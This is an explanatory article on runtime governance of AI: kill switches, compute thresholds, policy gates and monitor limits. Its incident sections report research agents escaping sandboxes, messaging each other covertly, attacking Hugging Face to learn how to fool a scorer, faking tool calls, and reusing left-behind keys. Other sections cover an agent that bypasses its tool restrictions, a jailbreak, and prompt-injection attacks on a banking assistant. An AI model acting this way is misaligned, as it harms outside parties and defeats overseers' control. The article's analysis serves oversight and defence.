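# Global runtime governance of advanced AI: monitoring, intervention and emergency shutdown of deployed systems

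## What runtime governance is and what it would control

Runtime governance of artificial intelligence is the control of AI systems while they run. It consists of rules for running systems and the means to observe them and intervene, by refusing a system a permission, slowing it down, restricting it or halting it. A company practises runtime governance on a small scale when it installs software to block certain actions by its own AI agent. No international body exists that could do this on the largest scale, by stopping a model in several countries at once.

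In 2026 the idea reached legislatures under the name "kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers, compare it to the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. A US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products; it was still in committee in mid-September, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

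Two older kinds of AI governance act earlier in a system's life than runtime governance. Pre-release evaluation tests a finished model before the public gets it, and limits on training restrict the computation used to make it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) assigns human oversight to the period when a system is deployed and acting in the world, and leaves design reviews and audits to the wider life cycle. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the software must be able to change what the agent does next, so a dashboard that only detects failures does not count as runtime governance.

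Pre-release tests are not enough for an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, with little supervision), because the agent may take different steps each time it gets the same task. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) conclude in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a tester has no single behaviour to verify. Their simplest example is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step is harmless alone, but the two together may leak data, and detecting this requires watching the sequence.

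### The parts of a deployed system

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until somebody runs it. A working system needs several more parts, which different firms usually control.

| Part | What it does | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make up the trained model; anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it | The developer, or everyone if the developer has published them |
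| Inference servers | Load the weights and compute outputs from inputs, a process called inference | The developer or a cloud company |
| Scaffold, or harness | Wraps the model in prompts, memory and a loop that calls it again and again | The developer, a software vendor or the customer |
| Tools | Let the model act: search, run code, query databases, send email | Many separate firms |
| Credentials | Make other computers accept the agent's actions | The organisation that puts the agent to work |
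| Chips | Do the arithmetic | A cloud company or data-centre owner |
| Power and network | Keep the chips running and connected | Utilities and telecoms firms |

Suppose a bank asks an agent to prepare a quarterly report. The scaffold sends the task to an inference server, whose chips run the weights and return text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as a query of the bank's accounts. The scaffold carries out the request with the bank's credentials, adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again. This loop may run for a few steps or for thousands. The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into action, so each request can be checked or refused before it is carried out.

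The same division of labour complicates any order to stop. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user who queries it, and the person who later fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold around it. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control over a given cutoff the "intervention owner", and they warn that this may not be the developer. In the example, the bank can cancel the agent's credentials but has no control over the model's weights. The developer can close the bank's account but may not know what the agent was doing in the database.

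### What training-compute thresholds leave out

The best-known legal triggers for advanced AI are based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This presumption remains in the consolidated text of July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations, but a later order revoked it on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Ansari compared these regimes with the emerging British one and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

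The arithmetic makes the omission plain. For large language models of the common dense type, guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, some 130 times below the EU line. Nothing in the formula changes when a customer later lets the model think a thousand times longer. The Act's own gloss, in AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, counts computation meant to enhance the model "prior to deployment". The guidelines also leave out the compute spent on a parent model whose abilities a developer distils into a smaller one.

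*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates, as a rule of thumb, that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27, operations. The studies behind the rule give values from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute ranges from 10^26 to 10^28 operations. Even the low end is ten times the EU threshold of 10^25, although the model's actual training compute is only a tenth of that threshold.

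Ord's main reservation was that the techniques of the time hit plateaus beyond which more inference did not improve results. Later measurements have weakened that reservation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models larger token budgets without retraining them. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14 hours. On one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

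A second route is to let the model make repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k; at p = 5%, fifty attempts give 92%. The gain is smaller in practice because attempts by the same model share its blind spots, and somebody must still recognise the right answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that letting a model resubmit its answer broadly improved scores. Separate parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model works inside a persistent environment.

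Scaffolds produce the most striking gains. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored at best 62.7% in the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations. At the lowest reasoning setting above none, changing the harness raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how the company had earlier tripled another model's score by much the same means. These are closed games with fixed rules, so the jump does not measure danger. But on the games that both harnesses solved, the better one used 49% fewer tokens, so a threshold on inference compute would have missed this gain entirely, as a threshold on training compute does.

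Extra inference helps more on some tasks than others. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget. AISI expects the largest gains where a model can check its own work, as in code, hacking and mathematics. In an earlier analysis of hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same absolute amount to the success rate, so each further gain took more inference than the last.

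EU law can also cover models below the 10^25 training-compute threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission may designate a model individually, and its guidance on agents notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But the automatic trigger counts only training compute, so a deployer who multiplies a model's reasoning budget or fits a better scaffold does not set it off. Regulating such changes in use means regulating systems while they run. Ord argues that simply adding inference compute to the count would not solve the problem, because the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on which model it is.

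### The control loop and its five objects

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act through physical machines, makes a runtime governance layer responsible for admitting capabilities, evaluating policy, monitoring, interrupting, rolling back, taking human approvals and keeping logs. These duties fit into a five-step loop of observing, judging, intervening, confirming the effect and permitting restart.

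In the bank example, the layer observes that the agent has read restricted deal data and now proposes to email a file to an outside address. Kaptein and colleagues would judge the proposal with a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. The probability for the same email can be low or high depending on the agent's path. If it is too high, the layer intervenes by holding the email, withdrawing a credential or halting the agent.

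Next, somebody has to confirm that the email was not sent and that no other copy of the agent is continuing the task. Ansari treats verification as separate from monitoring for a related reason: it provides grounds for believing the reports that monitoring produces. Restarting the agent needs its own permission, since server software commonly relaunches a process that has died, and a halt that doesn't prevent this may last only a few seconds.

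People cannot review every step of this loop. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a fleet of agents generates more approval requests than staff can read, and that hurried reviewers approve requests without properly checking them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* identifies a deeper conflict, since closely supervising an agent while it works defeats the autonomy that makes it an agent. Software will have to do most of the judging, while people write the rules and decide the exceptional cases.

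The loop would govern five things. Deployment is the decision to put a given model into service for given users. Permissions determine which tools, data and accounts the model may use. Control of inference determines whether servers run the model, for whom, and in which country. Scaling covers how many copies run, on how many chips, and with what budget for each task. Self-modification covers changes a system makes to itself, from rewriting its own prompts to training a successor.

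Controlling one of these leaves the others open. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that gets around its operators' restrictions on its email tool by writing its own function for sending email. The tool's permissions were set correctly, but the agent's ability to modify itself made them useless. Similarly, a cap on each customer's usage does little to limit a customer with a hundred accounts.

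### Enforceable, global and fail-safe

An enforceable control takes effect whether or not the party it binds wants it to. Telling an agent in its prompt never to email customer data makes it less likely to do so but can't stop it. Removing the agent's access to email does stop it, though the data might still get out another way. Checks that run inside the agent's own program are stronger than a prompt but weaker than removing access, because an agent that can write code may be able to bypass them.

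The same distinction applies to companies. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that every current framework depends on the AI provider's cooperation. It cites the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No provider paused. Sawaf concludes that self-governance is not governance, and proposes a judgment layer connected to the system at runtime but outside the provider's control. This conclusion goes too far, because a firm's own off-switch still stops a runaway agent if the firm uses it. But the switch cannot bind a firm that prefers not to use it. Binding such a firm requires an outside party that can make the control take effect and detect evasion.

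Runtime governance is global if every running copy of a covered system, in any country and on anyone's hardware, is within reach of some authority that can observe and stop it under common rules. Linked national shutdown switches would be enough, without a central one. Present practice is still very far from this. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide is almost impossible. Published weights and models small enough for home computers make a worldwide shutdown harder, because people can run them without a cloud company.

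A fail-safe control puts a system into a safe state when something breaks, including the control itself. An off-switch that waits for a stop command is not fail-safe, because a cut cable leaves the system running. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a reverse arrangement in which each data-center chip must receive a message from the authorities every minute or it stops working. But anyone who can jam the signal could then cause an outage, and if the chips run a hospital's systems or part of a power grid, the outage may do more harm than the fault. A fail-safe design therefore also needs a safe fallback, such as a handover to staff or to simpler software.

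### The test for every control

Each control in the following sections has to handle four situations. An honest operator makes a mistake, for example by giving an agent far wider credentials than its task needs. A dishonest operator hides servers, edits logs or reports one model while running another. An uncooperative state owns the chips and the power stations and commands the police who would have to enforce an outside order. A system may itself resist, by copying its weights elsewhere or disabling the software that monitors it.

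So far the evidence is encouraging only for the first. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen, including usage metering, rate limits and off-switches, already have a commercial technical basis in production. That finding applies when the deployer is cooperative and users have low to medium capability. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside a model, though not those on the surrounding platform. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment; a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. They consider developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners as adversaries, but not an AI system that itself resists control.

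Sawaf would reject any framework that does not hold across the whole range of threats at once. This standard is too strict for a single device, because a chip that stops a dishonest company is useful even if a determined government can defeat it. But the standard is fair for the control layer as a whole, because an operator, a state or an AI system trying to evade control needs only one case that the layer does not cover.

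## How AI systems have been stopped so far

Two episodes in the summer of 2026 tested the control loop. In June a government ordered a stop, and the company concerned carried it out. In July AI agents broke into another company's systems, and that company had to stop them without knowing whose they were.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms. Fable's filters diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

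On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

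The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Willison (2026) was running a script that greeted Fable about once a minute. The script got a reply at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. One user's log can't show when other people lost access, or how much of the evening Anthropic spent deciding and how much it spent switching off the model. The error message named another model, Opus 4.8, that customers could use instead.

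Access came back in stages. The *New York Times* reported on 26 June that the government was loosening its restrictions on Mythos (cited in Perez). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, and the government validated the fix. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

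The stop was worldwide and the restart was orderly, which is more than sceptics of the kill switch might have expected. But this was an easy case, because Anthropic controlled access to the only models the order named and it obeyed, while objecting in public that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. The same order would not have stopped a model whose weights strangers had already downloaded. The order also restricted only some users, by nationality, but nobody had built a way to sort users on that basis, so all of them lost access.

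### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

The July episode began inside OpenAI's research network. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments designed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

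OpenAI had weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to its technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The board was in an internal store of software packages that many sandboxes shared. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singled out this decision. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package store offline, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7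 July.

OpenAI had stopped the agents before the attack on Hugging Face, but restarted them too soon. Its staff had fixed the flaw they found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that agents were messaging one another again within a day of the restart. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many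 had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the answers.

The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, using other software flaws and credentials that people had left exposed online. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. According to Hugging Face's account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to the tests.

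The attack seems to have ended partly by accident. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, because the agents had not discussed any point at which many of them would run out of budget together. Probably nobody did this to protect Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack for another eight days. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July by revoking credentials and cutting network access. It also had to ask Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's environment that they were using to launch the attack.

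The daily counts fit this sequence. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, 7,677 fell on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its infrastructure. The credit is fair for the final lockout, but the attack had mostly subsided by then.

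Hugging Face did all this without knowing which model was behind the agents, and it still could not name the model when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. The company's security tools had produced signals during the attack, but according to noze nobody connected them in time.

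OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later another alarm went off in OpenAI's network, and on 20 July its investigators asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had taken them. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that this was how OpenAI learned it was the source. By then four days had passed since the public disclosure and a week since the last recorded action. Schneier remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Because the source was unknown for a week, a government could easily have blamed the wrong country.

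Locking the agents out of Hugging Face had not stopped them inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package store. Shutting down an agent therefore doesn't remove the access it has gained for others. OpenAI halted the ExploitGym runs and by 23 July reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and inference for the model and its derivatives. Although OpenAI had full control of its own machines, it took until 29 July, nine days after it traced the attack, to find and shut down the last running version, which had little traffic.

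The outside investigation supports much of the account of the agents' behaviour, but it did not cover OpenAI's response, which was outside the agreed scope. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and took a while to catch some of these readers' mistakes. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents under investigation had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

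### What usually stops a harmful AI system

Both episodes involved the most advanced models of their time. The best evidence on more ordinary systems is a study of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Perez, a law professor, used the catalogue as it stood in May 2026, before either episode, and set aside 80 incidents to develop the method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the remaining 1,400. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

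In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came about as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer's withdrawal of its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

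Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, belongs in the first row, and a Brazilian court's order against facial recognition in the São Paulo metro belongs in the third. Perez concludes that institutions usually stop harmful AI and switches rarely do. This overstates the contrast a little, because the categories record what prompted the stop, and an institution often needs a switch to carry out its decision. The Fable suspension would presumably count as an executive order, although Anthropic's software carried it out.

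It is also hard to decide what counts as a stop. The study excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete, so it records no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall, even though the mall withdrew its robots within days. But it does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

The study also covers what could have been done in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, somebody could have used an available stop and did not. OpenAI's decision of 27 June would fit this group. In the other 632, no stop was available, but one was possible. In 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to compel its use, and in the remaining 126 the technology was missing. The models classified no incident as impossible to stop, but a stop that would require new technology still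 counted as possible.

A reversal appears when the 632 incidents in the overall split are divided by type of harm and then by how autonomous the system was.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 |
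| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

Some AI systems were not stopped because nobody had the authority or the technology to stop them. American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years despite documented complaints about its accuracy and racial bias, because no institution was set up to review and suspend it. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not tell from the bright sky, and no system then existed that would have stopped the car in time.

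The database contains only what people report. A built-in cutoff that works without incident leaves little to report, so the count of 32 technical stops is probably too low, and 80% is not the overall rate at which harmful AI goes unstopped. The database includes near-harms but doesn't label them, so nobody can correct for this bias.

The two models' agreement was also modest. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa for feasibility was 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Many of the disagreements were over companies that could have switched off their own system but had no duty to. Where no other rule settled such a case, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, which works against the thesis that authority is what is missing. Authority was lacking in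 83% of the 469 possible-but-absent cases on which both models had agreed, slightly above the overall share of 80%. The models' agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 agreed cases, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five.

The classification of deepfakes matters more. By convention, the study classified harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as cases of missing authority, on the ground that victims mainly lack someone with a duty to take the content down. Perez tested this convention by reclassifying as technical the 78 cases in which it had broken a tie, which lowered the share lacking authority from 80% to 68%. This test understates the convention's effect, because the models had usually applied it themselves before any tie arose. Both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the share to 41%, while excluding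 them gives 67%. Missing authority therefore remains the more common gap unless one regards deepfakes as mainly a technical problem. There is a case for that view, since the study itself accepts that reliably screening such content in advance is not feasible.

The legal explanation still does not fit agentic systems, where technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. But this finding comes from an exploratory breakdown that Perez had not planned in advance, and it depends on the models' judgments of autonomy, which were among their least reliable. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face.

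## Permission to deploy a system and permission for it to act

Nearly all the stops described so far came after something had gone wrong. A permission requirement applies earlier, because the system cannot run, or cannot take a particular step, until it has permission. Providers and cloud companies give permission to run a model when they accept a customer. A policy gate, a checkpoint between an agent and its tools, allows or blocks each action.

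### Admitting a customer

The licences that providers grant today are commercial. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all control access by customer and project, and therefore rates per-deployment licensing as ready for use. A customer registers, accepts the terms and receives keys that its software sends with every request. OpenAI has six usage tiers, and customers qualify for the higher ones by paying amounts from $5 to $1,000. Google adds a separate consent step for some of the most capable models, including Claude Mythos. A regulator could build on this by making providers refuse keys to anyone without a public licence, but somebody would first have to decide which deployments need one. The usage tiers don't help with that decision because they are based on payment rather than intended use.

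Identity checks are also limited. All four companies can trace a request to an account, and Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances. Ansari distinguishes this from the full "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari discusses, argue that the US government should impose such rules on companies that supply computing power for advanced AI development. The rules would suit training, where a few large customers book long jobs, but nobody has worked out how to apply the same checks to inference, which involves a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

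Limits on where inference may run are even cruder. Anthropic's setting has two values, the United States or anywhere, while Google lets customers choose among regions. The resulting records show where the service admitted and routed a request, but they don't prove which physical chips processed it. Location is also a poor substitute for identity. The June order against Fable and Mythos was based on nationality, and a foreign employee in California would have passed any location test.

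Anyone who runs published weights on their own hardware needs no account, so account approval does not apply to them. For everyone else, a single approval may cover millions of later requests, so it does not prevent an approved customer's agent from paying the wrong person.

### Paying an invoice above the limit

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, describes a purchasing agent that may order only from approved suppliers and needs human approval above €5,000. Koch writes each rule as a tuple,

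κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩,

which names the acting party, the type of action, the resource it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person accountable for the rule. For a payment limit, these could be the agent, a payment, the company's bank account, an amount above €5,000, "send to a person", an approval record and the head of finance.

Suppose the agent receives a €6,200 invoice and an instruction to pay it. It acts under a delegated credential, or grant, which lets it use the accounts manager's authority within stated limits without having the manager's password.

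| Step | What happens | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The agent presents its identity and a grant that expires at 17:00 | Agent, manager, grant, expiry time |
| Propose | The model requests a payment, and the scaffold holds the request | Tool, payee, amount, invoice number |
| Check | The gate finds the supplier on the approved list but the amount over the limit | Both rules, the facts used, the decision to escalate |
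| Ask | A finance officer compares the invoice with the order and approves it | Officer, time, approval token for this payee and amount |
| Recheck | The gate confirms that the grant is still valid and the request unchanged | Second decision and its time |
| Pay | The payment tool runs | Bank reference and result |

If the officer refuses, the payment tool never runs, and the agent receives the refusal instead of a result. The recheck is needed because approval takes time. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which every grant has a start and an expiry time, and the gate can refresh its information when the agent prepares an action and again when the action takes effect. The prepared request stays tied to the grant it started with, so the agent cannot switch to a broader grant while the officer is deciding.

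An agent that wants to avoid the officer could split the invoice into two payments of €3,100. A limit on each payment would let both through, because it looks only at the request in hand. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts such limits with a running budget, which requires the gate to remember earlier payments. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives a rule of this kind: for each recipient k and day w, the gate stores the total already spent and allows a new payment v only if

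spent(k, w) + v ≤ c.

If c is €5,000, the gate allows the first €3,100 payment and blocks the second. But when several agents share a budget, two of them may both read a total of zero and pay €3,100 each before either payment is recorded. The gate therefore has to check the total and reserve the money in a single operation.

Companies increasingly write such rules as code, separate from the agent's own program, so that staff can review and change them independently. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that the policy language Cedar keeps no memory by design, which limits rules about the order of actions. *FAVA* (2026) examined public agent projects that contain instruction files for coding agents and found rules about order, such as running the tests before committing code, in 90% of them.

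### Which rules a gate can enforce

"Never pay an unapproved supplier" suits a gate, and "pay every valid invoice eventually" does not. The reason goes back to Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, who studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows what the program has done, but not what it will do next or what it might have done instead. Write P(σ) for "run σ obeys the rule". Any rule the monitor can enforce must then meet three conditions:

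- P judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- If P(τ) is false for an unfinished run τ, it stays false however τ continues, because the program might stop at any moment.
- If P(σ) is false, it is already false after some finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and rejects every message in the second. Basin et al. (2012) place access rules that depend on history in the same class, which includes the daily spending cap. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but Schneider adds that it cannot enforce all of them.

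A monitor cannot enforce the rule "pay every valid invoice eventually" because an unpaid invoice might still be paid tomorrow, so the monitor never has a point at which it should step in. It also cannot enforce a ban on leaking secrets exactly. Whether an email leaks a secret depends partly on whether the email would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor cannot determine that from a single run. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after the system reads a confidential file, which is safe but also blocks harmless emails.

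*More Enforceable Security Policies* showed that monitors that can insert or hold back actions can enforce more policies than monitors that can only terminate a program. Ray finds that this advantage does not carry over to a gate that must decide before each irreversible action. Suppose a rule requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can hold back actions could delay the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate must decide at once. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation comes. If it refuses, it also blocks payments that would have been confirmed. The practical answer is to change the rule, for example by refusing a second payment until somebody has confirmed the first.

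Ray's result also assumes that the gate has the relevant facts. A gate can easily read an amount, but applying the rule "never email personal data to outsiders" requires a judgment about what counts as personal data. A gate that leaves this judgment to a language model inherits the model's mistakes.

Koch turns these limits into a rubric for choosing which rules to enforce at runtime. A rule qualifies if the gate can detect what matters before the action, the rule is clear enough to apply mechanically, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. The €5,000 limit meets all four conditions. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, because fairness requires open-ended judgment, so Koch assigns it to system design, audits and human review. The rubric is sensible, though Koch has demonstrated it only on this invented case.

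### What tests of gates have found

The clearest gains come from narrow jobs with written rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn company policies into rules for a gate that runs without one. They tested it on simulated customer service. Without the gate, 66.3% of the airline agent's tool calls that changed something broke the policy clauses the researchers had encoded; with it, 2.6% did. The 66.3% figure assumes a strict reading of when the agent must ask customers for confirmation, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%. For a retail agent, the gate reduced the rate from 30.8% to 6.9%. The gate made each decision in microseconds. When the researchers rebuilt a rival system that consults a language model before every change, simulations took 74% longer on average.

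Writing the rules was the harder part. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline, and repaired or rejected those rules.

The same gate was also tested against attacks on a simulated banking assistant, in which text hidden in the data it read told the assistant to send money to an attacker. The attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although 16 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. One refused payment closely resembles the invoice example. A user asked the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, but the gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, and this account number appeared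 only in the file. Such a rule cannot distinguish a genuine new supplier from an attacker. An approved-supplier list solves the problem if somebody keeps it up to date.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a gate that tries to judge what the user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a fast model-based filter that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so its justifications cannot influence the decision. The gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example,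 a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A gate with a weaker judge can greatly hinder an agent's work. Ray ran a small open model as an agent through 949 test episodes, with and without a gate that used an even smaller model. With the gate, successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the gate blocked 78% of calls and task success dropped from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. A blocked agent tries something else, so recordings of ungated agents cannot fully predict how a gate will perform.

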